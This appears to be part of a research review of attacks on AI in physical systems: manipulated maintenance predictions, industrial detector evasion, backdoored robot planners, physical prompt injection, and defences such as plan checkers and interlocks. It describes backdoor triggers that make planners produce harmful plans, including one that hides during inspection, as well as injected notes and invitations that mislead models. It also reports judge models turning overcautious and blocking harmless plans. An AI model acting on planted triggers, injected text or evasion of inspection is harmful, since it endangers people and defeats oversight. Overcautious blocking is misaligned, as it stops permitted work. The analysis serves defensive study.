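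A missed alarm still matters because people are often the last safeguard. Mattos and colleagues note that operators have prevented contamination in real intrusions by switching to manual control, which they can do only if they know something is wrong. Estimating the damage from a missed alarm requires simulating the particular plant.

### Predicting when a machine will fail

A prognostic model takes recent readings from a machine and estimates its remaining useful life. If the estimate is too short, the owner pays for unnecessary maintenance. If it is too long, the owner may keep running the machine until it breaks.

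Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, attacked three such models. They used data on 100 engines, each with 21 sensors, from C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines that run until they fail. They left out seven sensors whose readings never changed and converted the readings from the other 14 to a common scale.

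Their attacker knows everything about the model and can alter each reading by up to 0.3 on that scale. One attack changes the readings in a single step, in the direction that most increases the model's error. The other takes 100 small steps and recalculates the direction each time. The next table shows the typical error in predicted life, in engine cycles, for 37 engines with long enough records. The errors under attack are calculated from the percentage increases that Mode and Hoque report.

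| Model | No attack | One-step attack | 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 7.9 | 26.2 | 39.1 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 5.8 | 19.5 | 32.1 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 5.8 | 17.0 | 31.5 |

An error of this size could be serious. Suppose an airline services an engine when the model predicts 30 remaining cycles. If that prediction is 32 cycles too long, the engine will have failed two cycles before maintenance is ordered. The table doesn't show how often this would happen, because root mean square error doesn't distinguish predictions that are too long from those that are too short. These attacks increased the error in whichever direction was easiest, whereas an attacker who wanted an engine to fail would need to raise the estimate.

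For one engine, the GRU model's estimate stayed almost constant for 104 cycles under the one-step attack and 129 cycles under the 100-step attack, although the engine was wearing out. This is dangerous because a maintenance engineer looking at the estimate would think the engine was healthy.

The attacker didn't need a copy of the model in use. When Mode and Hoque made the 100-step changes for the CNN and applied them to the GRU, the GRU's error rose from 5.8 to 24.1 cycles. Changes made for the GRU itself raised its error to 31.5 cycles.

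It is less clear whether 0.3 is a small change. Mode and Hoque consider it stealthy because the altered readings often stay within the sensors' limits, but they don't say how they scaled the readings. A change of 0.3 would be almost a third of a sensor's range if the scale runs from 0 to 1, but much less noticeable if the unit is standard deviations. They also don't run an anomaly detector on the altered readings. Their attacker gets access by attaching a device to the aircraft's internal network, and someone who can do that might be able to sabotage the aircraft more quickly in another way.

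A more recent study, *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), examines how the false readings affect the maintenance decision. In factories that use large language models as agents, the model may read a machine's predicted remaining life, look up a procedure and issue a work order. The study tested a safeguard for such agents on 10,196 samples from the NASA engine data. The safeguard relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot increase and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If the prediction ten cycles ago was 60 remaining cycles, it should be about 50 now. A prediction of 110 can't be right unless the earlier one was wrong, so the safeguard passes the case to a person.

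With a simpler check that only required the prediction to lie within a fixed range, an attacker who avoided detection could suppress maintenance on failing engines in 15.1 per cent of cases. The attacker could, for example, raise a failing engine's predicted life from 10 cycles to 80 and stay within the range. The wear rule reduced the 15.1 per cent to zero. On healthy engines, the attacker's success in causing wrong decisions fell from 52.9 to 4.6 per cent. The safeguard sent 2.7 per cent of clean samples to a person, so a fleet of 100 engines checked once per cycle would produce about three unnecessary referrals per cycle.

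The rule compares each prediction with earlier ones it accepted, so it depends on those being right. It must also allow a flat prediction for a new engine, because these models usually cap the predicted life at a maximum. An attacker who held the prediction at the cap from the start would apparently satisfy the rule, and Mode and Hoque produced a flat line much like that. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Text hidden in a maintenance manual can corrupt parts of a work order other than its urgency, and an attacker can create extra work by deliberately triggering referrals.

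A wrong prediction takes time to cause harm, which gives the owner more chances to discover the error. A mechanic may hear a worn bearing, or a scheduled inspection may find the wear. A plant that has replaced scheduled inspections with model-based maintenance has fewer of these chances.

### Fifty industrial studies

Only a few of these experiments involved a physical process, and the wider literature has the same weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviews 50 studies, 28 of which presented attacks, and sorts those attacks into seven types.

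| Type of attack | How it works | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Calculates which small changes to the input most increase the model's error | Accuracy fell from 95–99% to 30–40% |
| Saliency-based | Changes only the inputs that most influence the output | Accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points |
| GAN-generated | Uses a neural network trained to produce realistic false data | Up to 99% of malicious network traffic evaded detection |
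| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error how to avoid detection | Detection fell from 100% to 0% after about 600 rounds of training |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data | Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.5% |
| False data injection | Falsifies live sensor readings | One study, with no absolute figures |
| Hybrid | Combines several of the above | Accuracy fell from 98% to 38% |

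These numbers can't be compared directly as measures of danger. The fall from 95–99 to 30–40 per cent was in a model that analyses security logs, so it isn't direct evidence about pumps or valves. A defence that included training the model on attack samples brought its accuracy back above 80 per cent. The fall from 100 to 0 per cent was in a detector with fixed rules, and the attacker needed hundreds of rounds of feedback from it, which a real plant might notice. Alsaidlani and colleagues also don't always distinguish attack from defence. They cite the same F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false alarms) of 0.825 both as evidence of an attacker's strength and as the result of a detection system.

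Alsaidlani and colleagues' main criticism is that researchers test under simplified assumptions. Of the 28 attack studies, 14 considered only white-box attackers, six only black-box and five only gray-box, while three considered more than one kind. For a detector on a water plant, the team suggests that a realistic test should at least assume an intruder who can see the network traffic and the detector's output but not its internal calculations.

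The choice of data is another problem. Alsaidlani and colleagues list NSL-KDD with SWaT and WADI as a realistic industrial benchmark in their abstract, although they correctly explain later that its makers designed it for general network intrusion detection. NSL-KDD, released in 2009, is a cleaned-up version of data from a 1999 data-mining competition, which came from a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force computer network. It contains records of network connections, but no tank levels, pressures or valve positions. A study that uses only NSL-KDD can therefore show that a model misclassifies network traffic from the 1990s, but not that an attacker could hide a physical fault such as a burst pipe.

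One reviewed study used a real Siemens controller connected to simulated water tanks, and the attacks caused surges in the water level and shut the controller down. Their success rate in evading the detector ranged from 21 per cent for injection attacks to 100 per cent for reconnaissance, in which an intruder only gathers information about the system. Only one of the 50 studies measured the timing of a physical effect. In that study, the attacker updated the false signal every 0.093 seconds and varied a motor's speed between 100 and 280 revolutions per minute. None of the 50 measured how long a plant's control system had before a fail-safe would have to act.

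## Robots that plan with a tampered language model

An attacker can tamper with a robot's planning model before the robot reaches its owner, without ever visiting the building where it works. By contrast, an intruder who wants to falsify a water plant's readings has to reach its network or sensors while the plant is running. Tampering with the model leaves a backdoor that something the robot hears, reads or sees can trigger.

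### From a request to a list of actions

When someone asks a household robot to make coffee, a language model can turn the request into a plan: walk to the kitchen, find the cup, pick it up, put it under the coffee maker, and switch the machine on. Conventional control software then carries out each step by moving the wheels, arm and gripper. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, explain that the model often writes its output in a fixed format for this software, so an attacker who can change the text can also change the robot's movements.

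The control software limits what a plan can make the robot do. A robot with no program for cutting, for example, can't follow an instruction to cut someone. But a harmful plan may consist entirely of ordinary steps, such as picking up a box and dropping it in a bin when the box holds someone's medicine.

A general-purpose language model knows little about a particular robot's work, so manufacturers adapt it. In the arrangement studied by Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, the model runs on a central server and serves many robots. Each robot also has a soft prompt, a small block of trained numbers that goes to the model ahead of the user's request. In symbols,

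plan = F(P, request),

where F is the server's model and P is the soft prompt for, say, kitchen work. The attacker tampers only with P. F stays clean, so an inspection of the server's model would find nothing wrong.

### Seven planners with a backdoor

The Binghamton University team planted backdoors in planners built on seven open models. They trained the planners on 5,000 examples of household activities and tested them on plans from VirtualHome, a simulated home. Each planner had two triggers, and the harmful plan was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a person's hand.

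| Model | Harmful steps present, with trigger | Free of harmful steps, no trigger | Simulated tasks completed, clean planner | Simulated tasks completed, tampered planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 100% | 99.9% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 99.6–99.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.9% | 100% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6–99.7% | 99.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
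| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 97.3–98.6% | 99.8% | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 97.6–98.8% | 99.4% | – | – |

The first column of results shows the average share of the three steps that appeared in each plan, and fetching a knife accounts for two of those steps. An average of 97.3 per cent means that up to 8 per cent of the plans could have lacked the cut itself, if no other step was ever missing. Even then, the harmful step would have appeared in about 92 per cent of plans, so the attack on the text of the plan clearly works.

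The last two columns cover six tasks, such as reading a book or petting a cat, with no trigger present. The tampered planners did slightly better on average than the untampered ones, but results on single tasks changed much more, in both directions. With Llama-2-7B, success at working on a computer fell from 97 to 62 per cent, while success at watching television rose from 5 to 51 per cent. An owner comparing these results task by task would notice a change but would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage. Even the best of these planners failed at almost a third of simple chores, so few manufacturers would sell a robot that relied on one.

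There is much less evidence from a physical robot. The team put a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand on a table and asked a robot arm to serve an apple, including the trigger in the request. The robot carried out the harmful plan. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows this run and one normal run on the robot, plus one harmful and three normal runs in simulation. The team doesn't report how often the robot could complete a harmful plan, and a real person would probably move their hand away. The results may not carry over to a large proprietary model or a factory, because all the models were open, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks were domestic.

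### Models that move the arm directly

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns the camera image and the instruction directly into movements, without a written plan. Each movement is typically seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three such models by corrupting 4 per cent of the training demonstrations. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot carried out the attacker's whole sequence of movements. In simulation, the attacks succeeded in 75 per cent of trials with OpenVLA, 52 per cent with SpatialVLA and 48 per cent with π0-fast. On a real Franka arm running π0-fast, the attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time. The attacker's sequences were harmless, such as putting a piece of fried chicken in the bin.

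Without the trigger, the tampered arm completed its normal task only 60 per cent of the time, so a buyer might well reject the robot as clumsy before an attacker could use the backdoor.

One of the other attacks, an older backdoor called TabVLA that makes the gripper let go, succeeded in 93 to 95 per cent of simulated trials with π0-fast but only 20 per cent of trials on the arm. An assessor who has only simulated results for a backdoor should therefore treat them as very uncertain. The same caution applies to *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), which describes a backdoor that one phrase activates and another suppresses, so the robot could behave perfectly when an investigator examines it. The demonstration on a physical robot used scripted movements instead of a tampered model, and the researchers left the measured tests for later.

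### Checking the plan before the robot moves

When a robot's plan is written out, the owner has a chance to stop it. Several of the same Binghamton researchers built a check called PROTEA, in which a second language model judges whether a plan is harmful. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) compares this check with a simpler one that gives the judge the whole plan and a full description of the home at once. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description and examines one action at a time. After each action, another call to a language model updates the state of the home, so a plan of 12 actions takes about 24 calls.

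This should help when the harmful steps are far apart. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several other chores, and then serve coffee in that cup. No single step looks dangerous unless the judge tracks what is in the cup.

To test the checks, the team wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into ordinary household plans. They report recall (the share of harmful plans caught) and precision (the share of alarms that were correct), but not how often each check stopped a harmless plan. That can be estimated. The project's web page, *PROTEA*, gives a total of 1,438 plans. If the 750 ordinary plans that the team started with are the harmless ones, the other 688 are harmful, and

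false-alarm rate = recall × (688 / 750) × (1 / precision − 1).

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, simple check | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | False alarms, simple check | False alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 3% | 26% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 7% | 39% |

With these judges, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simple check and stopped far more harmless ones. Altaweel and colleagues explain that the judges became overcautious when they saw one action at a time. They objected to a robot approaching a bin or switching on a second light. PROTEA substantially raised the share of harmful plans that three other judges caught, even among the hardest plans. With the simple check, Phi-4 had caught 51 per cent of harmful plans, Mixtral 53 per cent and Llama 3.3 79 per cent.

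Even the lower false-alarm rates would be a nuisance at home. A robot that made 20 plans a day would stop needlessly about twice a day at a rate of 9 per cent, and about eight times at 39 per cent. Almost half the plans in the test were harmful, but hardly any would be in normal use. If one plan in 10,000 were harmful, the simple check with GPT-4o-mini would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and most owners would switch it off.

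Altaweel and colleagues did not report testing PROTEA on plans from a planner with the MuTRAP backdoor. Those plans are short and blatantly harmful, so a good judge would probably catch most of them. In the team's demonstration, a robot threw away a medicine container, which shows that a robot can carry out a harmful plan but not that PROTEA would stop one. PROTEA also assumes that the judge is trustworthy. If the planner and the judge came from the same compromised supplier, the judge might add very little protection.

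Other checks have similar weak points. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) tested RoboGuard, in which a language model writes safety rules for the situation and a program checks the robot's plan against them. Some harmful plans got through, and the researchers traced every one to a rule that the language model had written incorrectly. None of these checks can be used on a vision-language-action model, because it doesn't write a plan to inspect. Li and colleagues instead had a language model screen the instructions for triggers, which reduced the success rate of their attack on OpenVLA from 75 to 55 per cent.

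### How close the attacker has to be

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the robot, but somebody or something has to supply the trigger later. Al Nahian and colleagues assume that the attacker can add the trigger to the robot's input after delivery. The attacker could do this from another country if the robot accepts typed requests over the internet, but if it responds only to speech in a private kitchen, somebody would have to say the trigger there. *BEAT* (2025) uses an object in the camera's view as the trigger, so a resident could set off the attack by accident, at a time the attacker didn't choose.

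An attacker can sometimes mislead a robot's planner with a printed note, which requires visiting the site but not tampering with the model. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot's worktable with notes on it and asked three models where the robot should put the fruit. The notes succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. No robot arm moved in these trials, but Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on a real robotic vehicle.

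Samarakoon and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate to zero by covering all the text in the image. This works because the defender knows that a note has to contain readable text, but a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't cover it. Even against notes, covering all text would not suit a robot that has to read medicine labels.

### Why a clean test record proves little

If a planner produces no harmful plans in a test of 3,000 ordinary requests, an engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 will be harmful, provided that later requests resemble the test requests. An attacker with a backdoor breaks that condition by choosing a request that nobody would make in a test.

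Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. If it consisted of any two word-pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding it. But a crude backdoor can be detected without the exact trigger, because unrelated words may also set it off. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave one planner 20 triggers chosen as in earlier studies, unrelated words set off the harmful plan 40.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, five independent tries with odd words would have a 92 per cent chance of exposing the backdoor. With triggers chosen by the team's own method, the rate was 1.6 per cent, and five tries would have only an 8 per cent chance.

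Specialised tools do somewhat better than guessing. In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme on detecting backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main approaches in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, but works much less well on large models. The other works backwards from the model to a likely trigger, which takes a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, and nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model.

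A tampered soft prompt is easier to deal with because the manufacturer can discard it and train a new one. Al Nahian and colleagues needed only one graphics processor for each of their language-model experiments. But if the backdoor came from corrupted training data, training on the same data would put it back.

### One supplier, many robots

A shared model also changes how the risk is distributed. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of having a tampered planner. If the planners come from separate sources, about ten robots will be affected in a typical year. If all the robots use one supplier's planner, the average is still ten a year, but all 10,000 are affected in one year out of 1,000 and none in the rest. The difference may not matter to a household, but it should matter to a hospital group or warehouse operator, which might have to take every robot out of service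 on the same day.

The number of robots at risk depends on which component the attacker corrupted. A corrupted soft prompt for kitchen work affects the robots that use it, while a corrupted central model could affect all of the model's customers. The attacker must also get the trigger to each robot, which is much easier if the robots all take orders from one dispatch system. An assessor needs to know which components the robots share, which a list of robot models and serial numbers won't show.

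### Getting a tampered model adopted

All these attacks depend on somebody installing the tampered model. Al Nahian and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the training data or has access to the tuning process. *BEAT* assumes that users download a tampered model because it does well on standard tasks. The attack success rates don't measure how often these assumptions would hold.

An unknown attacker would probably find it difficult to get a tampered model adopted. Anyone can publish a model, but a robot manufacturer has good reason to download the original from its developer instead of a stranger's copy. A robot that sends plain text to a proprietary model has no soft prompt to corrupt, although *BEAT* points out that an attacker could use the customisation services that some proprietary developers offer.

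Attackers may find it easier to tamper with the training data. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and third-party models it uses. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the attack on OpenVLA still succeeded 61 per cent of the time when the corrupted share of the data was halved to 2 per cent. A manufacturer that pools demonstrations from many contributors might not notice such a small share.

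The most plausible attacker is a contractor who adapts robots for a particular hospital or factory, because the customer has already given them the necessary access. The contractor could probably sabotage the robot's ordinary software too, but a backdoor in the language model would be harder to find because reviewers can't read a model's weights the way they read code.

Buyers can reduce the risk of adopting a tampered component by requiring a record of where each model, soft prompt and dataset came from, and a digital signature on each file. A signature shows only that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it, so the supplier's data could still have been poisoned. Even perfect control of the supply chain would leave some risk. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up false shortcuts from ordinary training data, which an attacker may be able to exploit much like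 a planted trigger.

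## What changes when a fooled model can move something, and which defences reduce the harm

Hostile calendar invitations, false sensor readings and tampered robot planners have little in common technically, but an assessor can compare what happens after each one misleads a model. The time between the model's error and the harm is especially important because a defence has to act within that time.

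| Attacked system | Entry point | Attacker nearby? | Time from deception to harm | Reversible? | Who is hurt | Between model and actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | Microphone, by ultrasound or laser | Yes, or at least in view of the device | Seconds to unlock a door | The lock is; a theft or injury may not be | Residents | A PIN on some locks |
| Gemini in the home | Text from outside, such as an invitation | No | Seconds for shutters, hours for a boiler | Mostly, if someone notices | Residents | User confirmation and limits on what Gemini may operate |
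| Camera or face-recognition lock | Printed pattern or mask | Yes | Seconds at a door, about two seconds in front of a vehicle | Not if someone is injured | Residents or workers | A PIN at home; a fence or light curtain in a factory, if fitted |
| Plant detector or maintenance model | False readings | No, after breaking into the network | Minutes to hours for a missed alarm, weeks for a missed repair | A repair is costly; contamination may be permanent | Workers, customers and the owner | An operator, who has to notice the fault |
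| Robot planner | Tampered training data or model | Not to plant the backdoor, but perhaps to trigger it | Seconds | Often not | People near the robot | Limits in the control software, perhaps a check of the plan |

### Physics limits the attacker and worsens the damage

Light, sound and printed patterns become less effective with distance, so an attacker who targets a sensor has to get close or buy better equipment. An intruder in a water plant's network can be far away, but a false tank level still has to agree with the flows in and out. Xu and Li describe a similar limit on attacks against models that inspect network traffic. Altering a statistic such as the average message size helps the attacker only if a real sequence of valid messages could produce that average and still carry out the attack.

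Such limits can make a model easier to defend. Alsaidlani and colleagues conclude that training on attack samples suits machine-condition monitoring relatively well, because each sensor has a narrow physical range and the attacker has fewer changes to choose from. But ordinary sensor noise can also help the attacker by hiding the small errors in a false reading.

A calendar invitation avoids these physical obstacles because the text arrives exactly as the sender wrote it, yet the attack still has a physical effect in the home. Nassi and colleagues also started attacks from emails and shared documents, so a resident who blocks invitations from strangers closes only one of three routes.

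A physical effect is harder to reverse than a wrong answer on a screen. A user can delete a bad transcript, but nobody can undo a crushed hand or contaminated water that people have drunk. The flaw itself can also take much longer to fix. Google's second round of fixes to Gemini, which runs on its own servers, took about three months. Xu and Li point out that industrial devices stay in service for a long time, their protocols are hard to upgrade, and plants can't easily interrupt production. A flaw in a smart speaker's microphone will usually remain until the owner replaces the speaker.

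If an unrepaired flaw carries a 0.1 per cent chance of harm each month, the chance of harm is about 0.3 per cent over three months and about 11 per cent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰) over ten years.

### Heat, sound and motion carry the effects to other devices

A fooled model can also cause harm through devices it doesn't control. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2022) looked for such effects in a real house with 14 actuators, six sensors and 39 "if this happens, do that" automation rules.

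The team first analysed each rule's code to find what triggers it and what it does. They then added equations for how each appliance changes the temperature, humidity, light, sound, motion or smoke at a sensor, and took about 30 minutes of measurements per appliance to fit the equations to the house. Finally, a program searched for switching times at which the rules together would do something unsafe or unwanted. It found 16 cases, all of which occurred when the team repeated them in the house. By the team's comparison, none of three earlier tools would have found more than two of them.

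In five of the cases, a robot vacuum set off the motion sensor. One of the rules, meant to let residents in when they came home, then unlocked the patio door.

Other cases needed several machines at once. Sound levels in decibels don't add directly, so the researchers convert them before adding and then convert the total back:

total = 10·log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10) + 10^(L₃/10)).

To use invented figures, if an air conditioner, a washer and a dryer each produce 60 dB at the sensor, together they produce about 64.8 dB. Any two of them would stay below a sensor threshold of 64 dB, but all three would exceed it. In the house, the combination triggered rules that switched on a light, turned on the television and called the owner.

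This weakens the common defence of restricting which actions an assistant can take. A company might forbid its assistant to unlock doors but allow it to start the vacuum. In this house, an attacker who got the assistant to start the vacuum could still open the patio door. An assessor therefore has to check what each permitted action could trigger in a particular home.

None of the 16 cases requires fooling a model, because the motion sensor correctly detects movement. The count also doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary homes, because the researchers chose and installed the rules themselves and described a burglary but didn't stage one.

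The team compared three remedies. Adding a condition to a rule, such as not unlocking the door while the vacuum is running, prevented 14 of the 16 cases, but a resident who came home during cleaning would have to unlock the door by hand. Moving devices further apart prevented all 16, but it can create new problems. When the researchers moved the television and two sensors, three of the old effects disappeared, but the washer and dryer could then each set off the sound sensor on its own. Deleting rules also prevented all 16, but the owner would lose the functions those rules provided.

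### Making the model harder to fool

Adversarial training teaches a model with attacked inputs and their correct labels. For each training example x with label y, a program looks for the most damaging change δ within the size limit ε. It then adjusts the model's parameters, w, to reduce the error on the changed example. Over the whole training set, it looks for the w that will

minimise E[ max L(f_w(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

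Here f_w is the model, L measures its error and E is the average over the examples. Training takes a lot of computation because it repeatedly searches for δ, but the finished model need not be larger or slower, so this defence suits small devices.

Alsaidlani and colleagues report useful but limited gains from defences. One network-intrusion detector's accuracy rose from 93.7 to 97.9 per cent against attacks with ε up to 0.15. Models for industrial time series gained about 10 to 15 per cent in accuracy under attack. Protection weakens as the attacker makes larger changes. A model trained with added noise kept 92 per cent accuracy under moderate disturbance but only 84 to 86 per cent at a disturbance of 0.2. Another method reduced undetected poisoning attacks by about 30 per cent but raised more false alarms.

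Training that makes a model only somewhat harder to fool may not protect a lock that allows repeated attempts. If training cuts the attacker's chance per attempt from 90 to 50 per cent, an attacker who makes five independent attempts still has a 97 per cent chance of getting in. The training would help much more if the lock required a PIN after the first failure.

An input detector looks for manipulated inputs without changing the model. A simple version smooths the input slightly and checks whether the model's answer changes, since smoothing often destroys a finely tuned disturbance. It needs little computing power, but Xu and Li warn that smoothing can also erase short, important changes in an industrial signal.

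Other detectors compare the model's internal representation of an input, a list of numbers, with those of normal inputs. This can require more memory than a device has. If the list has 512 numbers of 4 bytes each, storing 10,000 normal examples takes about 20 megabytes. A detector can instead store averages and a 512 × 512 table of how the numbers vary together, which takes about 1 megabyte, but many microcontrollers have less working memory than that in total. This method also assumes that normal data have a simple, stable distribution, which may stop being true as equipment ages.

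A detector can also be too slow to use. Alsaidlani and colleagues reviewed one that takes 20 to 21 seconds to make a prediction. That would be acceptable for a tank that takes two hours to overflow, but useless for a vehicle two seconds away from a worker. They found no study that measured a defence's running time on a specific class of small industrial device, so a buyer can't tell from this literature which defences would suit a given device.

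A high detection rate may also come from a test in which the attacker made no effort to avoid the detector. An attacker who knows about it looks for a change that satisfies two conditions:

f(x + δ) = t and s(x + δ) < θ,

where t is the output the attacker wants, s is the detector's suspicion score and θ is its alarm threshold. This is harder than fooling the model alone, but Xu and Li report that some detectors perform substantially worse against such attackers. They treat results from tests without one as a baseline, not as evidence of security.

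False alarms remain a problem even for good detectors. RADIANT, which combines three autoencoders, had a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent in a test against gray-box attackers, according to Alsaidlani and colleagues. At that rate, a plant that checked one normal sample per second would get more than 1,000 false alarms a day.

Backdoors require different detectors. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that existing backdoor detectors look for a single strong link between a trigger and a harmful output, so a backdoor with many triggers should be harder to find. The argument is plausible, but they left formal study of defences to later work.

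### Safeguards around the model

User confirmation works best for rare and serious actions. A resident who has to approve every change to the lights will soon approve requests without reading them. An attacker can also fake confirmation, as in the second attack on Gemini. Asking for approval on a separate screen, outside the conversation the attacker can influence, would probably be safer.

Limits on permitted actions don't depend on the user's attention. For example, an engineer can keep a pump within a safe range of speeds whatever the model recommends. But Altaweel and colleagues argue that formal safety rules for robots require expert knowledge and usually don't carry over well to new settings.

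Their results also suggest that some harms are hard to put into rules. All six language models they used to check robot plans were worst at catching plans to throw away important items, such as keys, wallets and phones. A rule can forbid putting a metal fork in a microwave, but whether throwing an object away is harmful depends on what it means to its owner.

A redundant sensor provides a second measurement for comparison. If an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling each of two sensors, the chance of fooling both is 1 per cent. But if both sensors report through one gateway, and the attacker takes over that gateway in 5 per cent of attempts, the attacker's chance of success can't fall below 5 per cent however good the sensors are. CISA suggests checking AI outputs against vibration, temperature or voltage readings and against human senses. A mechanic can listen to a bearing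 without relying on the network, so that check is still available if an attacker controls the gateway.

Manual control is useful only if people still know how to operate the plant. CISA tells operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for doing so. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills and miss dangers that the AI misses. Regular practice would help, but it takes time from other work. When a model controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before an operator notices it, so the guidance recommends limiting such control unless a person takes part in the decisions.

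Xu and Li propose matching the response to the strength of the evidence. After a mildly suspicious reading, the system might measure again or request a second check at the gateway. It would isolate equipment or hand control to a person only when several kinds of evidence agreed. This should reduce unnecessary shutdowns, but every extra check uses some of the time before harm occurs, so the approach suits a slowly filling tank better than a moving robot.

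### After an attack has succeeded

Logs can help investigators find out what happened and prevent a repeat. CISA recommends recording an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the log so that investigators can tell its decisions from those of a person or another machine. A log kept only on the supervisory computer can miss an attack. If an intruder sends that computer false readings while the controllers receive the true ones, its log will show normal operation. A second log at the controllers would reveal the difference.

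An alert reduces harm only if someone can act on it in time. An alert that the boiler is on could save two days of heating, but one that the patio door is open may arrive after a burglar has entered.

Some effects, such as a changed temperature setting, are easy to reverse. A plant can also replace a corrupted model with a saved earlier copy. If data poisoning went unnoticed for months, though, that copy may be corrupted too.

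| Defence | Most useful for | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small changes like those used in training | Computing time for the manufacturer | Larger or unfamiliar changes |
| Input detection | Attackers who don't plan for the detector | Memory, delay and false alarms | Attackers who do |
| User confirmation | Rare, serious actions | The user's attention | Careless approval or false consent |
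| Limits on actions | Commands that are never needed | Expert time and lost features | Harm from permitted actions |
| Redundant sensors | One false source of readings | Equipment and maintenance | A shared network or gateway |
| Interlock | A danger that is simple to measure | Equipment, testing and unnecessary stops | Dangers it can't sense |
| Manual control | Slow faults that people can see | Staff and practice | Fast faults and forgotten skills |
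| Logs, alerts and reversal | Repeated attacks and reversible effects | Storage and staff time | Permanent harm |

### Does an interlock make the model's robustness unimportant?

An interlock such as a light curtain doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it stops the machine whether a printed patch or an ordinary error made the camera miss a worker. If the interlock always works, an attacker gains nothing by fooling the camera. A plant could reasonably decide to spend its money on interlocks instead of more robust models. CISA also advises against relying on the newest models for safety, writing that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

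The argument holds for dangers that the interlock covers. To use invented numbers, suppose a plant has a 2 per cent chance per year of an attack meant to make a tank overflow, and the same chance of an attack meant to hide a slow chemical overdose. Each attack has a 90 per cent chance of misleading the model. An independent float switch stops the overflow in all but one case in 1,000. The plant has no interlock for the overdose, and without an alarm the staff miss it half the time.

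| Change to the plant | Overflow, per year | Overdose, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000018 | 0.009 | 0.009018 |
| Float switch fails a tenth as often | 0.0000018 | 0.009 | 0.0090018 |
| Attacks mislead the model 30% of the time | 0.000006 | 0.003 | 0.003006 |

Improving the float switch hardly changes the total, because the overflow was already very unlikely. Making the model more robust cuts the total by two-thirds, almost entirely by preventing overdoses.

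An interlock that blocks dangerous commands can't prevent this overdose, because the harm comes from a missed alarm. The plant could add an independent device that shuts off the chemical when its concentration passes a limit. That is the best solution wherever a simple measurement reveals the danger. But a plant may have bought a learned detector to catch faults that fixed limits miss, such as a small leak that appears only as an unusual combination of readings that each look normal.

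This kind of harm is easy to overlook. CISA gives a fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, and the only risk it lists for a wrong prediction is replacing equipment too early. A failure the system doesn't predict could be much worse.

An interlock may also be less independent than it appears. If it reads the same falsified sensor as the model, both will fail. If engineers can reprogram it over the plant network, an intruder may be able to do so too, and intruders reached a plant's safety controllers in 2017. In the invented example, a float switch that failed in half of all attacks would raise the yearly chance of an overflow from 0.000018 to 0.009, making it as likely as the overdose.

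For some devices, blocking an action is dangerous. Ozmen and colleagues note that a security system might keep a door locked during a fire. A handle that always opens the door from the inside would let residents who can reach it get out, but it wouldn't help a neighbour get in to rescue someone.

A more robust model can also help keep an interlock in use. If attacks or ordinary errors repeatedly cause a model to command dangerous movements, the interlock will keep stopping production, and staff may be tempted to bypass it. In homes, a manufacturer can improve one model and send it to a million devices, but few owners will install a second sensor or an interlock. For many homes, and for faults that simple measurements cannot reveal, a robust model may be the main technical protection.

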